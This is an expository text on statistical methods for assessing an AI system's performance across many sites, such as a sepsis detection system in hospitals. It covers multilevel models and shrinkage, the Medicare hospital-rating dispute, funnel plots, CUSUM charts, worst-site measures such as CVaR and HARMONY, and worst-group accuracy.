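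The researchers who developed ISARIC 4C, a model that predicts which patients with COVID-19 will deteriorate, did this with 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. The C statistic was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. This consistency is reassuring, but each region supplied at least 3,000 patients, presumably from several hospitals, so the regional figures could hide differences between hospitals. With enough data, developers can hold out much smaller units. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* cites a heart failure study that compared ways of building a model across 225 general practices with 871,687 patients.

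A model's performance can be consistent across hospitals on one measure but not on another. *Perinatal risk assessment in pregnancies complicated by early‐onset fetal growth restriction* held out each hospital in turn to test a model that predicts serious harm to babies who grow too slowly in the womb. The AUROC averaged 0.82, with no detectable variation between hospitals beyond chance. The agreement between the average predicted risk and the actual rate of harm did vary, mainly because of one hospital with few patients, so more data are needed to tell whether the model is wrong there.

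*With foundation-model features, aggregator complexity does not improve cross-hospital discrimination* (2026) reports differences between hospitals that a single average would have hidden. The researchers tested AI for stomach-tissue images by holding out each of five hospitals in turn. One hospital was the hardest for almost every method they tried, and four versions of their own model all misclassified the same 555 of its slides (21%). Adjusting the image features to make them more alike across hospitals raised the AUROC at four hospitals, by as much as 0.02, but lowered it by 0.01 at the fifth.

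A hospital group that buys a finished product usually can't retrain it but can test its own multilevel model in the same way. It can leave out each hospital in turn, calculate a 95% prediction interval from the others, and check whether the omitted hospital's result falls inside, after allowing for chance error in that result. If many more than one in 20 results fall outside, the intervals are too narrow.

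*Untapped potential of multicenter studies*, a review of models that predict heart disease, points out that leaving out one centre at a time does not guarantee performance at kinds of site missing from the data. If every hospital in a dataset is a large teaching hospital, so is each held-out site, and the results are weak evidence of how the model would perform at a rural clinic.

### More patients or more sites

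A developer who wants a model to work at new sites gains more from adding sites than from adding patients at the old ones. In *Improving External Prediction in New Clusters with Mixed-Effects Models*, Zhang, Do and Lee (2026) split the squared error at a new hospital into three parts: error in the model's general coefficients, differences between hospitals, and differences between patients that the model cannot predict. More training data reduces only the first part. How a new hospital differs from the others remains unknown until it has recorded some outcomes.

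In their simulations, the second and third parts added up to 5, so no model could have an average error below 5. With 200 patients at ten sites, a multilevel model had an error of about 5.5. Increasing the number of patients to 1,000 at the same ten sites left the error at about 5.5, but spreading the 1,000 patients over 50 sites reduced it to 5.05.

Zhang and colleagues also compared a multilevel model with ordinary regression for predicting length of stay from real intensive-care records. They made the test deliberately hard by holding out the 20 hospitals with the most unusual average stays and training on the ten next most unusual. At the held-out hospitals, the multilevel model's error was 5% lower than ordinary regression's, though the researchers warn against expecting the same improvement at a typical hospital. The multilevel model's error was still more than twice as high at the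 held-out hospitals as at the training hospitals, where it could use each hospital's own past results.

### Multilevel models in AI evaluation

Government bodies that evaluate AI have begun to recommend these methods, but mostly for test questions. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3). The report distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a language model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance on all questions of a similar kind. A hospital group faces the same choice between describing an AI's performance at its own 50 hospitals and predicting its performance at hospitals like them.

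Keller and colleagues analysed 22 language models on three sets of questions, using a multilevel model in which each question has its own difficulty. Questions correspond to sites here, and the spread of their difficulties corresponds to τ. For generalized accuracy, this approach gave narrower confidence intervals than simple averaging, but it relies on more assumptions.

It also separated two kinds of inconsistency. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of the publication, compares a task of reading small tables with one of judging logical arguments. The language models averaged about 83% on both. Their performance differed more from question to question on the table task, while on the logic task they were more likely to answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. Two hospital groups with the same average sensitivity could differ in the same way. One group might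 have a few hospitals that fail persistently, while every hospital in the other fails occasionally, and fixing particular sites would help only the first group.

The UK AI Security Institute released a similar tool, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), the year before. *HiBayES* arranges results in nested levels: repeated attempts within questions, questions within subject areas, and subject areas within broader domains. The tool is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a stated assumption (a prior) about each unknown quantity and revises it using the data. Sharing information between levels lets analysts draw conclusions from fewer than 20 results per test, which matters when a single task can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

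In one example from Luettgau and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the questions gives about 78% because most of them tested reasoning, while the multilevel model put overall performance about midway between the two domains. Adding another thousand reasoning questions would change the pooled figure but not the multilevel one, which is the same difference as between case-weighted and site-weighted averages.

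Researchers have since applied the approach to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a multilevel model to 29,923 results from 54 language models on nine benchmarks. The language models ran with 13 scaffolds, the software that lets them use tools and act. The analysis includes terms for how well a particular language model suits a particular benchmark or scaffold, since these effects can change the rankings even when average performance stays the same. A similar analysis for hospitals would include a term for how well a particular product suits a particular hospital. Estimating that term requires results from several products at the same sites. The brain-tumour competition had such results, but most hospital groups don't.

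In all three projects the groups are questions, tasks, models or software, not places where people use an AI system, so a narrow interval for accuracy on similar questions gives no information about τ between hospitals. The same mathematics would work for hospitals or shops, and medical statisticians have applied it to hospitals for decades. But results from real sites depend on someone there recording what happened, whereas evaluators can write new questions and run them as often as they like.

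### When a normal distribution hides a disaster

The usual multilevel model assumes that sites' departures from the average follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. This assumption is suitable when many small influences make sites slightly better or worse, but not when most sites work well and a software fault disables the system at one of them.

The earlier group of 50 hospitals, where one hospital caught only 14 of 40 cases, illustrates the danger. Suppose the other 49 all have a true sensitivity of 85% and their results differ only by chance. A normal model would estimate τ at roughly 0.4, almost entirely because of the failing hospital. Under the fitted distribution, a hospital with a true sensitivity of 35% would be almost six standard deviations below the mean, which should happen at fewer than one hospital in 100 million. The model would therefore treat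 much of the failing hospital's shortfall as chance and shrink its result toward the mean, from 35% to about 58%.

The mistake is visible in the raw counts. If the hospital's true sensitivity were 58%, it would have less than a 1% chance of catching 14 or fewer of 40 cases. An analyst who finds a conflict like this should question the model's assumption of a normal distribution before questioning the hospital's result.

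Statisticians disagree about how much it matters when a multilevel model assumes the wrong distribution. According to *Misspecifying the Shape of a Random Effects Distribution* (2012), several studies found that wrongly assuming a normal distribution reduced accuracy only modestly, though the losses were larger when the true values fell into two distinct clusters. *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models* (2025) reports that when the true distribution has heavier tails, the fitted normal distribution adjusts its width and ends up similar to it overall. However, *Random Effects Misspecification and its Consequences for Prediction* (2024) finds that when groups come from a mixture of distributions, a normal model almost always gives larger errors for individual groups, especially small ones, although its prediction intervals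 still contain about the right share of true values overall.

Most of these findings concern error or interval coverage averaged across all sites. If one site in 50 is failing, the intervals for the other 49 can keep overall coverage close to 95% even when the failing site's interval is wrong. The normal model is usually adequate for a hospital group that wants an accurate picture of typical sites, but a group looking for rare disasters needs a different method.

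One fix is to use a distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t. In the first example, with a typical sensitivity of 85% and a τ of 0.7, the normal model puts about one site in 2,600 below 35%. A t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same central 95% range puts about one in 165 below that level. It also shrinks extreme results less, because they are more plausible under it. Another fix is a mixture model, which assumes that most sites belong to a working group and a few to a failing group, and estimates each site's probability of being in the failing group. Both methods need a fair number of sites, because the shape of the tails can't be estimated from a handful.

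### Too few sites to estimate τ

Thousands of patients at five hospitals still provide only five observations of how hospitals differ. Suppose an analyst knew the exact sensitivity at each of five sites and calculated a τ of 0.7. The 95% confidence interval for τ would run from about 0.4 to 2.0. If τ were 0.4, 95% of sites would have sensitivities between 71% and 93%, but if it were 2.0, that range would start at 10%. With 50 sites, the confidence interval would narrow to about 0.6 to 0.9.

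With few sites, the software may also estimate τ as exactly zero because chance could explain all the observed variation. The model then gives every site the same figure, and a careless reader may conclude that the sites do not differ.

The meta-analysis by Lee and colleagues includes an extremely wide prediction interval for four studies that did not clearly report how far ahead their models predicted sepsis. The pooled AUROC was 0.858, but the prediction interval ran from 0.183 to 0.994. An AUROC of 0.183 is far worse than chance, and nobody seriously expects a model to perform that badly. The interval is so wide because four studies are too few to predict the result of a fifth with much precision.

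Such a wide interval reflects the uncertainty better than a narrow one. Lee and colleagues used the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman adjustment, which widens intervals to allow for uncertainty in τ. A similar correction in the sensitivity example uses a larger multiplier and adds the uncertainty in the mean. With five sites, this widens the predicted range from 59–96% to about 40–98%. Even corrected intervals can be too narrow. Barreñada and colleagues found that all the methods they tried tended to understate the differences between hospitals, particularly for patients whose predicted risk was far from the average.

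A Bayesian analyst can use the prior to add outside knowledge about τ, but with few sites the prior may determine the result. Luettgau and colleagues, in their coding and reasoning example, used a prior that gives a 95% probability to a between-domain standard deviation below 0.2. This hardly affected the two scores because each domain had thousands of questions. A hospital group that used the same prior would be assuming that nearly all its sites lie between about 79% and 89%, and data from five small hospitals might never overturn that assumption. The group should base its prior on how much similar systems have varied elsewhere, then repeat the analysis with a wider prior to see whether the conclusions change.

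### Sites that are not interchangeable

Shrinkage also assumes that the sites are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect one site to do better than another. This is often false. *Statistical and Clinical Aspects of Hospital Outcomes Profiling* (2007) notes that the standard model for comparing hospital death rates implicitly assumes that a hospital's death rate is unrelated to how many patients it treats. If small hospitals really have higher death rates, the model pulls their estimates towards a mean set largely by better hospitals, and it pulls them the most because they have the fewest cases.

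The usual fix is to add the relevant characteristic to the model, as with the laboratory system, so that each site's estimate shrinks towards those of similar sites. *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015) recommends this for American hospital ratings, whose handling of small hospitals is disputed. As with any breakdown of results, the analyst should choose the characteristics in advance.

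Sites can also fail together. If 12 hospitals receive the same faulty update, a model that treats their failures as independent will lead the group to misjudge both the cause and the risk to the next hospital that installs it. The group can address this by adding a level for the software version between the portfolio and the hospital, following the nested structure of HiBayES. The model can then estimate how much of the variation comes from the versions and how much from the hospitals themselves, provided that the group has recorded which version each hospital was running and when.

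## Why small sites are hard to judge

Suppose 100 hospitals use a sepsis system that has an 85% chance of catching each case at every hospital, and each hospital has 50 cases a year. In a typical year, the lowest detection rate among the hospitals will be about 72% and the highest about 96%. Around six hospitals will record 76% or less, even though the system works as well there as at the others. The main objection to site-by-site reporting is that chance alone can decide which sites rank lowest.

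Chance can also make an ineffective remedy look successful. The bottom hospital's expected result next year is 85%, the same as every other hospital's. If the hospital group retrains that hospital's staff in the meantime, the training will seem to have added 13 points.

Small sites tend to fall at both ends of a list ranked by performance. If true sensitivity were 85% at every hospital, about one in six hospitals with 20 cases would record 75% or less by chance, but almost no hospital with 200 cases would. *When Public Reporting Misleads the Public* (Silber, 2019) describes the same pattern in an early study of heart-attack deaths at American hospitals. The overall death rate was about 20%, but rates at individual hospitals ranged from 0% to 100% and varied by far the most among those that treated few patients.

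Numbers this small are common. *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012) cites 2006 figures for heart-attack patients covered by Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. The median hospital had 15 such patients, and a quarter of hospitals had fewer than five.

Some of the differences between sites are real. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* covers 43,247 heart-attack patients at 68 Swedish hospitals. Raw death rates ranged from 3.5% to 17.3%, and a multilevel model narrowed the range to 6.3–12.2%. Another test is to measure the same sites twice. Darby, Davis and colleagues (2019), in *An administrative model for benchmarking hospitals on their 30-day sepsis mortality*, compared the adjusted death rates of 152 Pennsylvania hospitals in two successive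 years and found a correlation of 0.53. Pure chance would have produced a correlation close to zero.

### Funnel plots

A funnel plot shows which results are too extreme for chance to explain easily. As CRAN's *Funnel Plots for Indirectly-standardised ratios* explains, the analyst plots each site's result against its size, draws a line at the average and adds control limits on either side. For sensitivity, with a target of p₀ and n true cases, the limits are approximately

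p₀ ± z√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% limits and 3.09 for 99.8% limits. The limits are wide for small sites and narrow for large ones, which gives the plot its funnel shape.

| True cases at the site | Lower 95% limit | Lower 99.8% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% | 60% |
| 50 | 75% | 69% |
| 200 | 80% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 82% |

The lowest-scoring of the 100 hospitals, at 72%, is below the 95% limit but above the 99.8% limit. If all 100 are sound, two or three will fall below the 95% limit each year, while the 99.8% limit will produce a false alarm about once in ten years.

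In 2005, the statistician David Spiegelhalter set out how to use funnel plots to compare institutions. REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a case study from the UK's assessment of university research, describes a later refinement that stops the funnel from narrowing indefinitely. Without it, very large hospitals can fall outside the limits for trivial reasons, because adjustment for differences between patients is never perfect. One way to make the refinement is to add the between-site variance, τ², to the variance under the square root. If τ is 2 percentage points, the lower 99.8% limit for a site with 1,000 cases drops from 82% to 78%. But if the analyst includes failing sites when estimating τ, the limits widen and those sites may fall inside them.

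A result outside the limits is a reason to consider investigating a site, not proof that the site has failed. Using the limits this way suits regulators who cannot inspect every site. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2011) describes a move towards "risk-based" regulation, intended partly to reduce the burden of inspection and data collection.

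A small site inside the limits may still be failing. At a hospital with 20 cases, the exact lower 99.8% limit is ten missed cases, somewhat stricter than the table's approximation. If the true sensitivity had fallen to 60%, the hospital would reach that limit in only about one year in four.

### Testing many sites at once

The limit is stricter because the analyst runs many tests. An analyst who tests 100 sound sites and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm at each will get five false alarms on average and has a 99% chance of at least one. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of sites. Each site then has a false-alarm risk of 0.05%, and the risk of any false alarm across the portfolio is at most 5%.

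A less strict method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged sites that are sound. If a group sets this limit at 10% and flags 20 sites, it should expect about two to be false alarms. That is reasonable when a follow-up visit is cheap and a missed failure is dangerous.

Any correction makes real failures harder to detect. To see how much harder, let p₀ be the normal sensitivity and p₁ the sensitivity after a fall. The number of true cases needed is approximately

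n = ((z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

For a one-sided test, z₁ is 1.645 when the analyst has chosen one site in advance and 3.29 when the analyst splits the 5% risk of a false alarm across 100 sites. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it detects a real fall four times out of five. The table starts from 85% and shows how long a hospital with 20 sepsis cases a year would take to see the required number of cases.

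| Sensitivity falls to | Cases, one site named in advance | Time | Cases, 100 sites scanned | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 16 | 10 months | 40 | 2 years |
| 75% | 90 | 4½ years | 240 | 12 years |
| 80% | 340 | 17 years | 910 | 46 years |

The approximation is optimistic for the smallest numbers. An exact calculation raises the 16 cases to 22, or about 13 months.

Larger hospitals learn much faster. Darby and colleagues counted 115,213 sepsis patients in one year at their 152 hospitals, an average of 758 each. At that rate, 240 cases arrive in under four months. (They used a broad definition of sepsis based on billing codes, so a stricter definition would give fewer cases.)

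The small hospital will probably replace its software several times within those 12 years, so outcomes alone can't establish a fall from 85% to 75% there soon enough to be useful. A report that lists the hospital as "no different from average" should also state how large a failure would have been detectable from its data. By the same formula, in a scan of 100 sites, the hospital's 20 cases from one year would reliably show only a fall to about 50% or lower.

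Naming a site in advance saves a lot of time, but the reason for naming it can't come from the results being tested. For example, a group can test a hospital separately because the hospital has just changed its laboratory system. If the group picks the hospital because it came last in this year's list, the group needs new cases for the test.

### Charts that follow each case

Annual figures respond slowly to a sudden change. If sensitivity drops from 85% to 60% in October, the annual average is still about 79%. Combining several years, as Medicare does for its hospital death rates, reduces noise but makes a recent failure even harder to see.

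A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, updates a score after every true case. When the chart is set to detect a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 60%, each missed case adds ln(0.40/0.15), or 0.98, and each caught case subtracts ln(0.85/0.60), or 0.35. The score can't go below zero, so years of good results don't delay a later alarm. With an alarm threshold of 4.5, five misses in a row trigger an alarm. At a site that has fallen to 60%, the score rises by an average of 0.18 per case and crosses the threshold after roughly 20 to 25 cases.

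Running many charts brings back the problem of multiple tests. If the threshold gives one false alarm per 1,000 cases, 100 hospitals with 20 cases each a year would produce two false alarms annually. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. A chart that uses a hospital's own past sensitivity as its baseline also misses a system that has worked badly there since installation, because its sensitivity hasn't changed.

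### How shrinkage can hide a failing site

Multilevel models deal with chance extremes by pulling the results of small sites towards the average, but this can also make a site that really is performing badly look ordinary. The best-documented dispute about this problem concerns Hospital Compare, the website on which Medicare published hospital death rates.

In 2007 Medicare introduced a multilevel model to stabilise the figures for small hospitals. Silber calculates that, for the smallest fifth of hospitals, the model gave a weight of only about 0.05 to a hospital's own death rate and the rest to the rate expected for its patients at a typical hospital. If 30% of a small hospital's heart-attack patients died when the expected rate was 15%, the published figure would be about 16%.

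*Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, which Silber co-wrote, asks whether the average-looking results of small hospitals are "a discovery or an assumption". A single small hospital has too few patients to answer this, but small hospitals as a group have plenty. The researchers fitted the model to two years of records and tested it on the next six months. They matched each of 1,302 patients at the hospitals with the fewest heart attack patients to five similar patients at the busiest hospitals.

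| | Death rate, smallest hospitals | Death rate, similar patients at the busiest hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted by Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted when the model includes patient volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

At the smallest hospitals, about 369 patients died, but Medicare's model predicted 301. The gap is more than four times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Adding patient volume to the model almost eliminated the gap.

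The change also affects which hospitals get flagged. Silber reports that Medicare's model identified 30 of 4,396 hospitals as having unusually high death rates, while a model that included hospital characteristics identified 1,028, nearly a quarter of the total. Many of the additional hospitals were probably flagged mainly because they resemble hospitals with high death rates, not because their own records prove a problem.

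### The statisticians' reply

Medicare had already commissioned a report from a committee of American and Canadian statisticians, partly to answer such criticism. In it, Ash and colleagues defended multilevel models and argued that a large reduction in reported variation is right when hospitals truly differ little.

In a public comment published by CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, critics objected that shrinkage labels most hospitals "average". For chronic lung disease, shrinkage had narrowed the range of hospital death rates from 5.4–11.1% to 8.0–9.1%. The narrowing alone doesn't show whether shrinkage removed noise or hid real differences, because either would narrow the range. The comparison of small hospitals as a group is better evidence because it checks the predictions against actual deaths.

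Ash and colleagues agreed that Medicare should make it a priority to consider shrinking each hospital's estimate towards the average for similar hospitals. But they neither endorsed nor rejected using patient volume to define similar hospitals, for three reasons. Good small hospitals could be rated worse because other small hospitals perform poorly. Low volume may be a result of poor quality, if patients have learned to go elsewhere. And small hospitals may treat patients who are sicker in ways that the records don't capture. They were more comfortable with using the number of beds, which does not depend on recent performance.

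Silber expects Medicare to object that excellent small hospitals would suffer, and replies that the current model reports small hospitals as average however good or bad they are. Silber proposes telling patients instead that a hospital is too small for a stable estimate, but that hospitals like it have performed poorly. Silber concedes that this would not tell the hospital whether it is better or worse than its peers.

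Both sides agree that a hospital's size should not affect its expected death rate, the standard Medicare uses to judge it. If size did, a small hospital with many deaths could look acceptable because other small hospitals have many deaths too. One committee member did argue for including size, saying in an American Public Health Association conference abstract that this would give good hospitals of every size a better chance of recognition.

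Whether a site's size matters depends on what the analyst measures. *Impact of hospital sepsis case volume on mortality in sepsis patients* combined 17 studies and found 10% lower odds of death at high-volume hospitals, though results differed greatly between studies. *Do small hospitals have lower quality?* found that in England, the death rate from heart attacks was about 1.5 percentage points lower in hospitals with more than 550 beds than in those with fewer than 400. It found no significant link between size and deaths from stroke or hip fracture.

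Even if hospital size is linked to deaths, it also may not be linked to an AI system's sensitivity. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model's AUROC was slightly higher at community hospitals than at academic ones. A hospital group can test for a link between size and sensitivity in its own data. Thirty hospitals with 20 cases each have 600 cases in total, enough to estimate their combined sensitivity with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the multilevel estimates for these hospitals average 84% but the AI system caught only 76% of their cases, the multilevel model is shrinking the estimates towards the wrong level. This check can't identify an individual failing hospital among the 30.

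Ash and colleagues also recommend publishing the probability that a hospital's performance is worse than a stated limit. They criticise a congressional rule that penalises any hospital with more readmissions than expected, because it treats 11 readmissions against an expected 10 the same as 110 against an expected 100.

For the hospital that caught 12 of 20 sepsis cases, the earlier multilevel model gives a 78% probability that true sensitivity is below the required 75%, and a 15% probability that it is below 60%. The 78% probability is a good reason to investigate, whereas a single estimate of 69% might not prompt any action.

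### Borrowing strength from related sites

Shrinking a site's estimate towards those of similar sites is a form of borrowing strength, which means using data from related groups to improve the estimate for a small one. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) develops a version for groups defined by race, age and sex. The paper uses records of diabetes patients from 130 American hospitals and a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Even in a sample of 5,000 patients, nearly half of the 32 groups had fewer than 25 members.

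Their method predicts each group's result from its race, age band and sex, and from clinical averages such as the number of earlier hospital stays. It also includes a separate term for each group, so it can reproduce the group's own result if the data support it. A penalty shrinks all these terms and removes those that add little. The researchers set the penalty's strength by cross-validation.

The estimates were much more accurate than those made separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer, though two older shrinkage methods did about as well. The new method also provides confidence intervals, which were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones. A 20% reduction is equivalent to having about 1.6 times as much data, so 20 cases would give about the precision of 30, still far less than that of 240.

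A hospital group could use the method with laboratory system, software version and number of beds in place of race, age and sex. It would work well for failures that several sites share, such as a fault in one laboratory system. It could still miss a failure whose cause is unique to one small site, because the penalty would shrink that site's separate term. Herlihy and colleagues tested the method in only two settings and did not compare sites in either, so a hospital group would have to validate it first.

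They also found no detectable difference between groups in the share of true cases the model missed. They did not conclude that the groups were equal, because the wide intervals showed that the samples were too small to tell. A hospital group should interpret "no significant difference" at its small sites the same way.

The number of records can also exaggerate the amount of evidence, because many may come from the same person. In one speech recognition dataset, 4,282 recordings came from only 105 speakers. Averaging each speaker's results first made the uncertainty intervals much wider. Similarly, a small hospital may have thousands of hourly risk scores but only 20 patients with sepsis.

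### Choosing which records to check

At many sites, someone has to read patients' records to establish who had the condition, and choosing the records carefully saves work. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients a year, 20 of them with sepsis, and the system flags 115 patients, including 17 of the 20. The three missed cases are among the other 885 patients, so a random check of 100 unflagged records would usually find none of them.

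Reviewers could instead read the records of all 100 unflagged patients who received antibiotics, because missed cases are more likely there. But if they read only these records, they won't find cases that the doctors also missed, and sensitivity will look better than it is. They should also check a random sample of the remaining 785, for example one in ten, and count each case found in that sample as ten.

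That correction is right on average but very noisy. If the reviewers find two missed cases among the patients who had antibiotics and none in the random sample, the estimated sensitivity is 17/19, or 89%. If they also find one in the random sample, it counts as ten missed cases, and the estimate drops to 17/29, or 59%. Targeted checking saves effort, but the estimate still depends on the few true cases at the site.

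The hospital can find more cases by running the current system on stored records. Five years of records would provide about 100 cases, enough to detect a fall to 75% at a site named in advance. But stored records may be more complete than the data that reach the system in real time, so this test can miss failures caused by delayed laboratory results or a broken connection.

### Checks that need no outcomes

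Staff can notice some failures without knowing who had sepsis, because those failures change what the system receives or produces. The hospital in the last example has only 20 sepsis cases a year but 115 alerts, or about 19 every two months. If a fault cut that number to eight, staff would have reason to suspect a problem, because chance alone would produce a count that low only about 0.3% of the time. In the same two months, the hospital would have only three or four patients with sepsis.

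Staff can detect a fault even sooner by tracking missing inputs. Suppose 10% of patients normally lack a blood count when the system calculates their score. The hospital sees about 19 patients a week, so about two should lack one. If 11 do, the staff know within a week that something has changed, though not yet whether it has affected sensitivity.

Both checks can miss failures. If the system starts catching seven cases instead of 17 but raises 108 false alarms instead of 98, the total is still 115 alerts. The alert rate can also change for harmless reasons, such as a flu season or a new surgical ward. A count of missing inputs won't detect a laboratory result that arrives on time in the wrong units, although a check for implausible values might. If the system has always worked poorly for a hospital's patients, its inputs and alert rate can remain steady.

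A hospital group can also send a fixed set of records from known sepsis cases through the live system at each site. If the system flags 45 of 50 at most hospitals and 20 at one, the group has found a technical fault there without waiting for new patients. Since every site receives the same records, the test can't measure how well the system works for a hospital's own patients.

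## Reporting the worst sites

A hospital group that has measured its sepsis detection system at every site still needs a summary, because few managers will read a separate row for each hospital. Suppose the group has 20 hospitals with equal numbers of sepsis cases. Sensitivity is 90% at 12 of them, 85% at five, 70% at two and 40% at one, so the mean is 84.25%. A second group with 84.25% sensitivity at every hospital would have the same mean, but only the first group has a hospital where the system misses 60% of cases.

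Measures of the tail, the lowest part of the range of site results, tell the two groups apart.

| Measure | Question it answers | Uneven group | Even group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | How well does the system do across all hospitals? | 84.25% | 84.25% |
| Median | How well does it do at the middle hospital? | 90% | 84.25% |
| Minimum | How well does it do at the worst hospital? | 40% | 84.25% |
| 10th percentile | What level do at least nine in ten hospitals reach? | 70% | 84.25% |
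| CVaR, worst 10% | How well does it do, on average, at the worst tenth of hospitals? | 55% | 84.25% |
| Share below 80% | How many hospitals miss the standard? | 15% | 0% |

The median makes the uneven group look better than the even one, because more than half its hospitals are at 90%.

### Choosing a measure of the tail

The minimum is the easiest to explain, and it identifies a particular site. But it depends on one site's result, and it tends to fall as the number of sites grows. A chain with 500 shops will usually have a lower minimum than a chain with 20, even if its system is just as good.

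A low quantile such as the 10th percentile is easier to compare between portfolios of different sizes, but it doesn't reflect how bad the results below it are. If the worst hospital dropped from 40% to zero, the 10th percentile would still be 70%.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the depth of the failures into account. Investors use it to measure the average loss in the worst share of outcomes, and for sites it is the average result among the worst share. Arrange the results of k equally weighted sites from lowest to highest, p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₖ, and let α be the chosen share. If αk is a whole number m, then

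CVaR = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

For the worst tenth of 20 hospitals, m is 2 and the CVaR is (40 + 70)/2 = 55%. If the worst hospital dropped to zero, it would be 35%. A general formula also covers shares that don't correspond to a whole number of sites:

CVaR = maximum over c of [c − (1/αk) × sum over j of max(c − pⱼ, 0)]

For the worst eighth, αk is 2.5. The maximum is at c = 70, where only the worst hospital falls short, by 30 points, so the CVaR is 70 − 30/2.5 = 58%. Averaging the lowest three hospitals, giving the third half weight, produces the same result. The CVaR approaches the minimum as α shrinks and equals the mean when α is 100%, so a group should choose α before it sees the results.

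The share of sites below a standard is useful for planning repairs, but it depends heavily on the standard chosen. At 80%, three hospitals in the uneven group fail and none in the even group do. At 85%, the uneven group still has three failures, but all 20 hospitals in the even group now fail too, by less than a point each. The share also doesn't show how far each site falls below the standard, so a hospital at 79% counts the same as one at 40%.

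The size of the worst group can be measured as a share of hospitals or of patients. In this example, the three weak hospitals make up 15% by either measure because all the hospitals are the same size, and they account for 38% of all missed cases. If each of the three had a third as many cases as each of the others, they would still be 15% of the hospitals but would have only about 6% of the patients. The share of hospitals shows how many sites need repair, and the share of patients shows how many people depend on those sites.

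So far the example has treated each hospital's true sensitivity as known. In practice the group has only a limited number of cases from each hospital, but it can report the probability that a hospital is below the standard. Suppose each hospital had 40 cases, and that before seeing them the analyst considered every sensitivity from 0% to 100% equally plausible. The probability of being below 80% is about 7% for a hospital that caught 36 cases, 26% for one that caught 34, 95% for one that caught 28, and practically 100% for the one that caught 16. Adding the probabilities for all the hospitals gives an expected number of five below the standard, although only three recorded less than 80%. A multilevel model would give somewhat different probabilities.

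### Measuring how evenly performance is spread

A newer measure describes how even a model's performance is, rather than its worst results. In *The Flaw of Averages*, Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025) ask whether a language model's overall benchmark score represents its performance across the benchmark's subdomains. For example, a model that knows little about plants could score high on a biology test made up mostly of microbiology questions.

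Their measure, HARMONY, gives each subdomain a mass that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the mean. Let wᵢ be subdomain i's share of the questions, aᵢ the model's accuracy on it, μ the overall accuracy, and b a scale for differences in accuracy. Then

gᵢ = wᵢ exp(−((aᵢ − μ)/b)²), divided by the sum of the same expression over all k subdomains

HARMONY = −(sum of gᵢ ln gᵢ) / ln k

The second line is entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a quantity is divided, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The scale b is at least two percentage points, and it is larger when accuracies vary widely around their median.

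The researchers calculated HARMONY for 36 language models on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. Removing questions that were too similar to others made most of the uneven benchmarks more balanced. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, remained fairly stable, but scores on PubMedQA, which covers medical research, often changed significantly. As models got larger, their performance became less even in two model families and more even in two others.

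The formula also works for hospitals instead of subdomains. The even group scores 1 and the uneven group about 0.54. Most of that drop comes from the 12 good hospitals, which get hardly any mass because they lie almost six points above the mean. If the three weak hospitals got no mass and the other 17 got equal mass, the score would still be 0.95. The score would stay at 0.54 if the worst hospital fell from 40% to zero, and twenty hospitals all at 40% would get the maximum score of 1.

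HARMONY can show a hospital group that its average is unrepresentative, but it can't replace a measure of performance at the worst sites. Uzunoğlu and colleagues recommend reporting HARMONY beside accuracy, and caution that it depends on how the analyst divides the questions into subdomains.

### Worst-group accuracy in machine learning

Researchers who train image and language models have reported worst-group accuracy for years. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues trained models on data in which a misleading clue usually matched the right answer. In one dataset, Waterbirds, most photographs of waterbirds had water in the background. A model that learned to recognise water would do well on average but fail on waterbirds photographed over land, which made up 56 of the 4,795 training images.

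Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's predictions are. The researchers used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which minimises the loss in whichever group currently has the highest:

minimise over models: maximum over groups g of (average loss in group g)

At first this did little to help. The networks were large enough to memorise the training images, so the loss was close to zero in every group and the new objective could improve almost nothing, while the failures appeared only on new images. Group DRO worked much better when the researchers stopped training early or added a strong penalty that prevented memorisation. The table compares ordinary training, run until the model fitted its data, with group DRO stopped early. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the model sorts by hair colour, and MultiNLI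 contains pairs of sentences that may contradict each other.

| | Average, ordinary training | Worst group, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
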